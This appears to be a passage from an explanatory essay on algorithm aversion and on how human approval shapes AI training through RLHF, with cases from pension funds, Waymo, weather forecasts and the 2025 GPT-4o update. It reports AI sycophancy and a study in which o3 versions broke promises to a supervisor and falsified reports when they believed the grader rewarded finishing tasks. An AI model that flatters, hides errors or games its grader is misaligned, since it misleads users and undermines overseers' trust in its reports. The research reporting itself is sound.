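Managers may also be better at rejecting bad forecasts than at finding the best one. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people choosing between forecasting models don't always pick the best but are often good at avoiding the worst. It also mentions case studies in which managers found and corrected poor statistical forecasts. Some of what looks like algorithm aversion in a company's records may therefore be managers rightly rejecting or correcting poor forecasts.

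Overriding an algorithm's advice can also be better for the user but worse for the organisation. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* studied the introduction of an algorithm that recommended locations to drivers on a large ridesharing platform. Drivers' own experience and their tendency to follow other drivers helped explain why they rejected it. The paper notes that algorithms with system-wide goals can conflict with users' own incentives. A driver sent to a quiet district may be right to conclude that the advice was bad for them, even if it shortened passengers' waits across the city. Other drivers who copy that driver's refusal may never have seen the algorithm make an error.

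### Doctors who see only some of the outcomes

Doctors who use diagnostic AI often can't check the advice they reject. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a machine recommends an action, such as a biopsy, and the decision-maker must act to learn how good the recommendation was. A doctor who rejects a recommended biopsy gets no result to compare with the advice.

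This can make a calibrated adviser appear to fail repeatedly. Suppose an AI system flags patients whose chance of having cancer is 30%, which is high enough to justify a biopsy. Then 70% of the biopsies will find nothing, and the first five will all find nothing 17% of the time. A doctor who counts each negative biopsy as an error will see a run of five errors, even though the system stated the risk correctly every time. If the doctor then stops ordering biopsies for flagged patients, the doctor won't learn which of them have cancer, at least until they develop symptoms, and the system's record in the doctor's eyes will stay at zero out of five.

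The missing outcomes can also make an unreliable system look good. When it recommends against a biopsy and the doctor agrees, nobody immediately learns of any cancer it missed. Because the doctor sees its false alarms but not its misses, they may trust it too little when it recommends a biopsy and too much when it doesn't. A hospital can correct both mistakes by following up patients who did not have a biopsy, including those the system flagged.

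### Pension funds that fire their investment managers

Plan sponsors, the organisations that run pension funds, face a similar decision about human advisers. They hire outside firms to invest the money and can fire them, and later returns show whether firing one paid off. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (2008), Goyal and Wahal studied 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003 and measured excess returns, or returns above a benchmark.

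Sponsors tended to hire firms that had recently earned large excess returns, but those returns did not continue. According to LeCompte's summary of a 2006 draft of the paper, newly hired managers of US shares earned average excess returns of 12.0% before they were hired and 0.7% afterwards. Sponsors fired firms for various reasons, including poor performance. Fired firms typically went on to earn excess returns indistinguishable from zero, and sometimes positive ones. Goyal and Wahal also found that sponsors who replaced one firm with another would have earned the same excess returns if they had kept the firm they fired.

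A few bad years are weak evidence that a manager lacks skill. Suppose half of all managers beat their benchmark by an average of 1% a year and the other half only match it, and that luck varies each year's result with a standard deviation of 6%. A skilled manager then falls short of the benchmark in 43% of years and an unskilled one in 50%. About 8% of skilled managers and 12.5% of unskilled ones will have three bad years in a row, so such a run multiplies the odds that a manager is unskilled by only about 1.5. After that run, the sponsor should expect the manager to beat the benchmark by 0.4% a year, compared with 0.5% for a new manager picked at random. Replacing the manager would gain 0.1% a year, and the cost of switching portfolios could easily be larger.

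The evidence from pension funds therefore supports part of the worry about AI advisers, because professionals with large sums at stake fire advisers and gain nothing by it on average. But the alternative was about as good as the adviser, so most of these decisions wasted effort and fees rather than replacing a good adviser with a bad one. Sponsors also had many motives, so the study can't show how many dismissals were reactions to a run of bad years.

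Choosing advisers for their good runs may do more harm. Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, examined how sponsors allocated $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017. Past returns and personal connections strongly influenced which firms sponsors hired, and those firms then earned significantly less than the ones they passed over.

### California's freeway restriction on Waymo

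Regulators sometimes have to decide whether to restrict an automated system that is safer than people on average. Waymo's driverless taxis act without giving anyone advice, so a regulator can't accept or reject their decisions one at a time, but it can limit where they drive.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on November 11 by barring the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing.

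Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the DMV had imposed restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents on May 18. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

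After the November order, Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It kept driving on city streets and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents." It also cites a safety record of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Before it lifts the order, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not set a date for a decision.

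Waymo's cars completed many trips between these failures, so the failures were not strictly a run of errors. But they seem to share a cause, and three cars at one closure are little more evidence than one. The incursions that happened after a fix are more informative. Suppose the DMV had thought the fix was 80% likely to work, with a 5% chance of another incursion by November if it worked and a 60% chance if it didn't. One new incursion would then cut the probability that the fix had worked to 25%.

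The cars could be unsafe in work zones even if their overall injury crash rate is 82% lower than humans', because an average can hide a serious local fault. In a hypothetical example, work zones make up 0.5% of all miles driven and are all on freeways, which make up 20% of miles. Humans have the same crash rate everywhere. Waymo's cars have 85% fewer injury crashes than humans outside work zones but six times as many inside them. Their overall rate is still 82% lower. The table shows the effect of different restrictions if human drivers took over the restricted miles.

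| Restriction on the driverless cars | Injury crashes, where humans alone would have 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 179 |
| No driving in work zones | 154 |
| No driving on freeways | 320 |
| No driving anywhere | 1,000 |

Restricting the cars only in work zones prevents injuries, even though they are much safer than human drivers overall. Banning them from all driving would be a very bad response to the same fault. The freeway ban is harder to judge, but in this example it causes more injuries than it prevents. It would prevent as many injuries as it caused only if the cars were about 34 times as dangerous as human drivers in work zones.

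The DMV still has good reasons to choose the wider limit. An instruction to stay out of work zones doesn't help if the car fails to recognise one. Waymo could keep cars away from closures that road authorities announce in advance, but not from those missing from its maps. The 82% average is also a poor guide to freeways, because Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas and suspended them for part of the year, so most of the miles were probably on city streets. A car that enters a closed work zone may also meet workers on foot, and a short record without injuries is weak evidence that they are safe. Even if 20 incursions had hurt nobody, the chance of an injury in each could still be as high as 14%.

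The order also avoids some of the problems with permanent abandonment, because it leaves Waymo's city service alone and states what the company must show to return to freeways. Testing with specialists on board can produce that evidence while limiting the danger. Waymo's decision to pause freeway rides in other states was also reasonable, since all its cars share the faulty software. Whether the restriction remains reasonable depends on how the DMV responds to new evidence. If tests show that the fault is gone and the ban stays, there will be little to justify the extra crashes by human drivers on freeways.

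### Programmers who distrust their tools

Programmers have continued to adopt AI tools while losing trust in them. In the annual user survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. The share who used the tools or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84%. If the same people answered both questions in 2025, at least 30% of them distrusted the tools but used them or planned to.

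It can be sensible for programmers to keep using a tool that is often wrong. They can run the suggested code, test it and discard it if it fails, so the tool can still save time when checking is quick. Programmers who have become more suspicious may check more code without using the tool any less. Some programmers may also have little choice, because their employer expects them to use it.

These surveys measure how much people say they trust AI and whether they use it at all, not how many of its suggestions they accept. The respondents are also a different group each year. A programmer who switched assistants after a bad week would still count as a user, and the surveys can't show how many did so.

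## How user approval becomes a training signal

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, so those judgements can change a model. An insulin calculator, by contrast, stays the same when a patient overrides it. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns many individual approvals into a score and trains the model to earn a high one. Whether people's reactions to runs of errors affect training depends on what goes into that score.

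### From comparisons to a trained model

Raters or users first compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict these choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry form, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

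Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time.

Next, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from the model it started as. Training aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has a simple form:

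new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β).

Suppose raters give an undeserved bonus of one point to answers that agree with the user. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4. A model that agreed with 10% of mistaken users before training would agree with 45% of them afterwards.

A much smaller bias can have the same effect if β is lower. If raters choose the agreeing answer over an equally good one 55% of the time, its bonus is only 0.2 points, but at β = 0.1 that also multiplies its odds by about 7.4. Real training only approximates this ideal solution, so these figures show the direction and rough size of the effect.

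Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out when training increases sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They then tested public reward models on many prompts in which a user stated a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

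They also tested a simpler way of using a reward model: generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates rose, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce a language model's sycophancy, depending on the question.

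### Why runs of errors rarely reach the reward model

A standard reward model scores one answer at a time, given the prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation. If a user gets three wrong answers in three separate conversations, the reward model scores each one with no record of the others. A run of errors can affect the score only if it happens within one conversation and the text shows it, for example because the user has pointed out the earlier mistakes.

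Abandonment can influence training only indirectly. A user who is already annoyed may give a thumbs-down to an answer they would otherwise have let pass. Users who leave also lower retention, which a developer can compare between versions of a model. Paid raters who expect errors may judge later answers more harshly, although they usually can't abandon the model they are rating.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that an update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. It also says that OpenAI tests new versions with a small number of users before general release, and compares versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", which could include retention.

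*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love Reactions", heart emojis that users can attach to an answer. The researchers chose them partly because they correlate with longer-term measures such as retention. They list other possible signals, including whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. The paper does not describe a reward specifically for avoiding abandonment.

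Thumbs ratings would only weakly reflect how people react to runs of errors. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 10% of wrong answers, but to 30% of those that follow two other wrong answers. If the adviser is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, only 4% of its errors follow two others, so the average thumbs-down rate for an error rises from 10% to 10.8%. Training would then penalise all errors slightly more, without specifically discouraging runs. Users who leave also stop rating answers, so the data come increasingly from those who stay.

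Retention figures could respond much more strongly, but not necessarily to accuracy. If users leave after noticing three errors in a row, and they notice every error, an adviser that is right 80% of the time has a 27% chance of losing a given user within 50 answers. For an equally accurate version whose errors are noticed only half the time, the chance is about 4%. A developer who chose the version with better retention would be choosing the one whose mistakes are harder to spot.

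### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit this behaviour, and on April 28 it began restoring the earlier version.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including the thumbs ratings, fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The company added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

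A hypothetical calculation shows how a second signal can have this effect. Suppose users' tastes stay the same, and the main reward subtracts one point for a flattering answer while the thumbs-based reward adds one. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.6 points, and training at β = 0.5 cuts the odds of a flattering answer by about 70%. If the main reward has only 40% of the weight, flattery raises the combined reward by 0.2 points, and the odds rise by about half.

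OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and the results of its automated tests looked good. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. A brief trial is also a poor way to detect abandonment, because many users won't encounter a run of bad answers before the trial ends.

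This is the clearest public case of user approval feeding into a model's training and then into the decision to release it. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the thumbs ratings did, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results for an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data. The problem was also that the model approved of users too much, so the episode does not show users punishing a model for errors.

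### How strongly people prefer agreement

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. Many later papers treated preference training as the main cause of sycophancy. Research since then suggests that the preference for matching answers is real but depends heavily on the question and who is judging.

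Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that eleven AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends, yet people trusted the sycophantic models more. A preprint covering two of the experiments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that sycophancy raised the rated quality of answers by 9% and people's stated likelihood of using the model again by 13%.

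These results make it doubtful that retention figures would correct a training signal that rewards agreement. But participants stated their intentions right after receiving the advice, before they could learn whether it had helped them. Also, in the experiment where people discussed a real conflict, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who prefer approval to condemnation might not prefer it to a fair assessment, which could partly agree with them.

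Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same preference in three collections of human judgements that researchers use for training. They used an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader classed as invalid, the last column below gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

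| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, but training can magnify it. Excluding ties, people in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. If a reward model turned that entire preference into a bonus for agreement, training at β = 0.5 would roughly double the odds of an agreeable answer. With the Community Alignment data, the odds would rise by about a fifth.

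Much of that bonus would be deserved, because users are often right, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. But a model trained on many such cases could learn to agree in general. On invalid moral claims, training on the Chatbot Arena data would reward agreement, while training on the Community Alignment data would slightly discourage it.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Rewarding comforting words might therefore not change the substance of the advice.

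Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share a mistake in the prompt that an independent rater might spot. Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. The large figure for Chatbot Arena, where people also judge answers to their own prompts, is consistent with the suggestion, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

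### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

A preference in the data doesn't show how much training on that data changes a model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small open models. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, before going through preference training.

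Most of the models' sycophancy was present before preference training. After learning from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, on all three tests (factual questions, opinions and personal advice). Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, OLMo 3, had its largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, in a later stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

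This is strong evidence against human preferences being the main cause of sycophancy in these models. It doesn't rule out an indirect influence, because more advanced AI models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues also measured sycophancy from the models' internal activity, and in all three families the answers that raters preferred scored higher on average than the ones they rejected. Preference training could add more sycophancy to a larger model, or to one trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users.

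Shapira and colleagues' analysis helps explain why the results vary. Training multiplies the odds of behaviour the model already shows, so it changes little when the starting model almost always or almost never agrees with a mistaken user. It can change the most when the model is about as likely to agree as not. Whether training then makes agreement more or less common depends on whether the reward favours agreement on that question.

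### Errors that raters miss

Raters can also reward wrong answers because they don't notice the mistakes. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a language model better at convincing time-pressed people that its answers were correct, without making it better at the tasks.

In a study by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded about half of the people who disagreed with it when they weren't told the correct answers. Ordinary AI answers are less deliberately persuasive, but the people rating them may also check them less carefully than the study's participants did.

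Training can favour hidden errors even when raters dislike wrong answers on average. Suppose the user holds a false belief. Of the answers that agree with it, nine in ten are subtly wrong, and raters choose these over a correction 60% of the time. The rest are blatantly wrong, and raters choose them over a correction only 1% of the time. If all corrections have the same score, the agreeing answers score about 0.1 points lower on average. Yet training at β = 0.5 doubles the odds of agreement, because it makes the subtle answers much more common while almost eliminating the blatant ones.

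This happens because training depends on the average of e^(r/β), where the highest-scoring answers count most. Shapira and colleagues prove that strong optimisation can therefore make a behaviour more common even if its average reward is lower. In the example, users would see fewer blatant mistakes and would probably be less likely to abandon the adviser, even though it would mislead them more often.

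Raters can reward unwarranted confidence in the same way. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and raters compare two versions of each answer, one that admits this uncertainty and one that gives the same answer with complete certainty. Suppose also that they choose the certain version 65% of the time when they notice no mistake, but only 20% of the time when they do. If they notice half the mistakes, they will choose the certain version in 56% of all comparisons.

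A reward model that can't identify wrong answers would give confident ones a bonus of about 0.24 points, and training at β = 0.5 would multiply the odds of a confident answer by 1.6. Admitting uncertainty would be the better strategy only if raters noticed more than 83% of the mistakes. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rater who likes confident answers can make a well-calibrated model overconfident. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, by contrast, users learned whether each answer was right, and confident errors damaged their trust.

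### When AI models do the rating

Human ratings are expensive, so developers also use AI models as judges, usually with a written list of criteria called a rubric. An AI judge can check some facts better than a hurried person, but it can also reward agreement with the user if the rubric describes a desirable quality poorly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values they chose because AI judges seemed likely to confuse them with sycophancy. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write rubrics for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Each value also had a rubric that rewarded its opposite.

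The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. This gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps, and it reached 6 points for supportiveness. Among twenty randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so the problem lies in particular rubrics rather than in AI judges in general.

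The same study examined the 50 values most likely to lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers, and linked 76% of them to overconfidence about facts and 86% to emotional validation. This suggests that a judge asked to reward a pleasant quality can end up rewarding unjustified certainty. But the training experiment measured agreement, so it doesn't show how much such a judge would damage a model's calibration.

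AI judges may also favour particular sources of advice. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave language models a version of the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion. In mid-2024, they asked eight models how much they trusted algorithms and human experts with 27 tasks. All eight rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

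The models chose differently when they could see each source's track record. Bo and colleagues showed them ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them. The models now tended to favour the algorithm, often even when it was the less accurate one. This consistent bias disappeared when both sources were labelled as algorithms.

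In January 2026, the researchers repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The table shows how often the published regressions imply a model would bet on the more accurate source in a typical task.

| Language models | When the human was more accurate | When the algorithm was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
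| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The newer models mostly followed the evidence, and their remaining bias towards algorithms was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Their stated trust had also shifted. On average they rated humans and algorithms about equally, but when the two ratings differed, the algorithm's was usually higher.

This bias may matter little in ordinary training, because the judge compares two unlabelled answers that both come from AI models. It matters more if an answer cites a human expert or a statistical model, or if the user is asking whether to stop using an algorithm. A biased judge could then train the adviser to recommend the wrong source. The test was easy, with a gap of 40 percentage points in accuracy, and Bo and colleagues did not test whether a run of errors would lead an AI judge to switch too soon.

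### Models that learn what their grader wants

The rewards described so far make particular kinds of answer more likely. A model might instead learn to work out what its grader wants and supply it, even in situations its training never covered. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training. These versions had been trained to improve their capabilities but had received no safety training.

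A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the first copy was more willing than the second to finish tasks by any means, the model was following the grader.

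In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The late version followed the grader more than the early one did, whether the competing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

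The experiment shows that training on a score can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts the score will reward. It doesn't show that thumbs ratings make models seek approval, because the graders in these documents were automated systems that score code, and the training run rewarded capability rather than user approval. A model that learned to seek approval through such training could state its confidence accurately when it predicted that someone would check, and overstate it when it predicted that the user would take its word.

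## Whether seeking approval makes advice cautious and conventional

If overseers punish visible errors too heavily, an adviser that depends on their approval has a reason to be cautious. It could recommend options with predictable results, keep its forecasts close to the average, or give the answer that most people or most other advisers would give. These habits can lead to opposite advice, though they are easy to confuse.

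Suppose shares return 7% a year on average. Most analysts expect one company's shares to return 15%, but an adviser's own evidence points to 2%. If the adviser prioritizes predictable results, it recommends a government bond. If it keeps its forecasts near the average, it predicts a return of 5% or 6%. If it follows the consensus, it predicts 15% and recommends buying the shares, which is the riskiest choice.

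Cautious advice and conventional advice win approval from overseers who assign blame differently. An overseer who weighs losses more heavily than gains prefers cautious advice because its results are predictable. For example, an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 2 is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than a sure gain of 1. But an overseer who counts losses double values that chance at only 0.5 and so prefers the sure gain.

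Forecasts near the average suit an overseer who complains only about large misses. Suppose a bakery usually sells 50 loaves a day, but today it has an 80% chance of selling 10 and a 20% chance of selling 90. A forecast of 50 will miss by 40 either way, while a forecast of 10 will probably be exactly right but could miss by 80. An overseer who most values exact forecasts, as many people in Dietvorst's experiments did, would reward the bolder forecast of 10.

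Repeating the consensus helps when the overseer excuses mistakes that everyone made.

### Two illustrations

The numbers in both illustrations are invented. Adviser B is right 80% of the time, and the overseer blames it for every error. Adviser C gives consensus advice and is right 70% of the time, and the overseer excuses its errors because anyone would have made them. A correct answer scores +1, an excused error −1 and a blamed error −x. The average scores are

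B: 0.8 − 0.2x

C: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

An overseer who minds a blamed error more than twice as much as an excused one (x > 2) will prefer C, the less accurate adviser.

This probably exaggerates C's advantage, because B will often agree with the consensus, and the overseer may excuse the errors B shares with it. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and B disagrees with the consensus on 20% of them and is right on three quarters of those. B is still right 80% of the time and C 70%, but now C wins only when x exceeds 5.

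B could also decide case by case when to depart from the consensus. If its own answer has a probability p of being right, departing earns p − (1 − p)x on average and conforming earns 1 − 2p. Departing is better when p exceeds (1 + x)/(3 + x), a threshold of 50% when x is 1, 60% when x is 2 and 75% when x is 5. As blame increases, B therefore withholds its least certain disagreements first, including many that are more likely right than wrong.

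The other illustration concerns runs of errors. Suppose an overseer dismisses an adviser after noticing three errors in a row, and treats an unnoticed error as a correct answer. If q is the rate of noticed errors, the expected number of cases before dismissal is

(q^−3 − 1)/(1 − q).

An adviser that is wrong 20% of the time, with every error noticed, lasts about 155 cases. One that is wrong 30% of the time, with a third of its errors noticed, makes a noticed error in only 10% of cases and lasts about 1,110. The worse adviser would last longer if the overseer noticed fewer than two thirds of its errors.

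Conventional errors may be harder to notice, because an overseer who checks the advice with someone else hears the same wrong answer. Errors of caution can also stay hidden, since nobody sees the profit from an investment they didn't make. But vague or persuasive advice hides errors too, so dismissing advisers after visible runs of errors rewards concealment in general. This rule would also affect a language model only indirectly, since runs of errors rarely reach the reward model.

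### Herding and yes-men

The economists Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own valuable information. This is rational for the manager, even though it is inefficient for society.

Their explanation assumes that skilled managers tend to see the same evidence. When two managers make the same mistake, both may be skilled but unlucky. A manager who errs alone is more likely to be unskilled. Suppose half of all managers are skilled and receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while each unskilled manager receives a random signal that is right half the time. The table shows the probability an employer should assign to a manager being skilled, assuming both managers acted on their own information.

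| | The other manager was right | The other manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This manager was right | 65% | 53% |
| This manager was wrong | 13% | 46% |

Before the decision, the employer puts the chance that the manager is skilled at 50%. Being wrong along with the other manager lowers that estimate by 4 points, and being wrong alone lowers it by 37. If the employer can't tell how strong the manager's evidence was, a manager who cares only about reputation should copy the other manager unless at least 88% sure that the other is wrong. This incentive depends on skilled managers making the same errors, because if their errors were independent, being wrong together would look just as bad as being wrong alone.

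*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes a different kind of conformity, in firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective judgement. These workers have an incentive to move their reports towards what the supervisor already believes. A firm may do better to give up incentive pay, so that workers have no reason to be dishonest. This kind of conformity is the economic counterpart of sycophancy, and it needn't make advice cautious or conventional, because workers will tell a supervisor with an eccentric plan for a risky takeover that the plan is sound.

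The threat of rejection can even favour risky advice. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser knows more than the decision-maker about several projects, but the decision-maker can reject them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better once recommended, even if another would be better for both sides.

Suppose project A is always worth 5, while project B is worth 1 or 8 with equal probability. A is worth more on average. But an honest adviser recommends B only when it is worth 8, so a decision-maker whose alternative is worth 6 would accept B and reject A. An adviser who gains nothing from a rejection is therefore tempted to recommend B even when it is worth 1. This temptation is limited because a decision-maker who expects it will start to doubt recommendations of B. Still, the adviser most afraid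 of being ignored may favour the riskier project.

### Distorted rain forecasts

Some weather forecasts look as if fear of blame has distorted them. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of the US broadcaster's forecasts with the weather at 42 places over 14 months. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

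A popular explanation is that viewers complain more about an unexpected soaking than about carrying an umbrella for nothing. This can be tested against the rest of the data. Suppose a forecaster minimises squared error but gives rainy days four times as much weight as dry ones. When the true chance of rain is p, the forecaster will state

4p / (1 + 3p).

A true chance of 5.5% would become a forecast of 19%, which closely matches the observed distortion. But a true chance of 40% would become a forecast of 73%, and same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Blame could still be the cause if viewers resented only rain that followed a forecast of dry weather.

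Bickel and Kim give a more mundane explanation. The Weather Channel's forecasters set the probabilities only indirectly. They changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The software counted any chance below 30% as dry and seems to have treated all such chances as nearly equivalent. In a later paper, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim again attribute the results to the company's "forecasting policies and tools".

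The forecasts weren't consistently cautious either. It rained after 18% of same-day forecasts overall, so those 20% forecasts were too close to the average. Forecasts for eight or nine days ahead, which people rarely adjusted, were too extreme. Computers often produced forecasts of 0% or 60%, but nine days later it rained between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the forecast.

The distortion seems smaller in later data. In two tables covering November 2008 to October 2010, *TWC Southeast* and *TWC West*, it rained 17% and 16% of the time after a 20% forecast. These figures combine all lead times, so they don't show whether the same-day forecasts had improved.

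The Weather Channel's forecasts show that a trusted adviser can publish distorted probabilities for years, but they are poor evidence that fear of blame causes the distortion. If an AI adviser overstates small risks, researchers should likewise check its software and instructions before concluding that it learned to do so from users' disapproval.

### Raters' preference for typical text

The best evidence that human approval favours conventional answers from language models comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that raters prefer familiar text, and that training magnifies this preference. They measured how typical an answer was by the probability that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, would produce it. They then modelled the reward as

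reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability of the answer).

*Verbalized Sampling* compared 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal ratings for correctness. The more typical answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. The paper measures this preference with α, which is above zero if raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

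With this reward, the ideal solution to the usual training problem becomes

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

As before, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose there are two equally good answers, which the base model gives 60% and 40% of the time. The trained model gives the more common answer 69% of the time if γ is 2 and 88% of the time if γ is 5. These values of γ are illustrative. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), so their figures can't be put directly into the formula for a whole answer.

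The preference for typical text may not be a bias, since familiar wording is often easier to read and a rater could reasonably call an easier answer more helpful. Training on this preference amplifies whatever the base model already does most often, cautious or not, so a model that usually tells unhappy employees to resign would do so even more.

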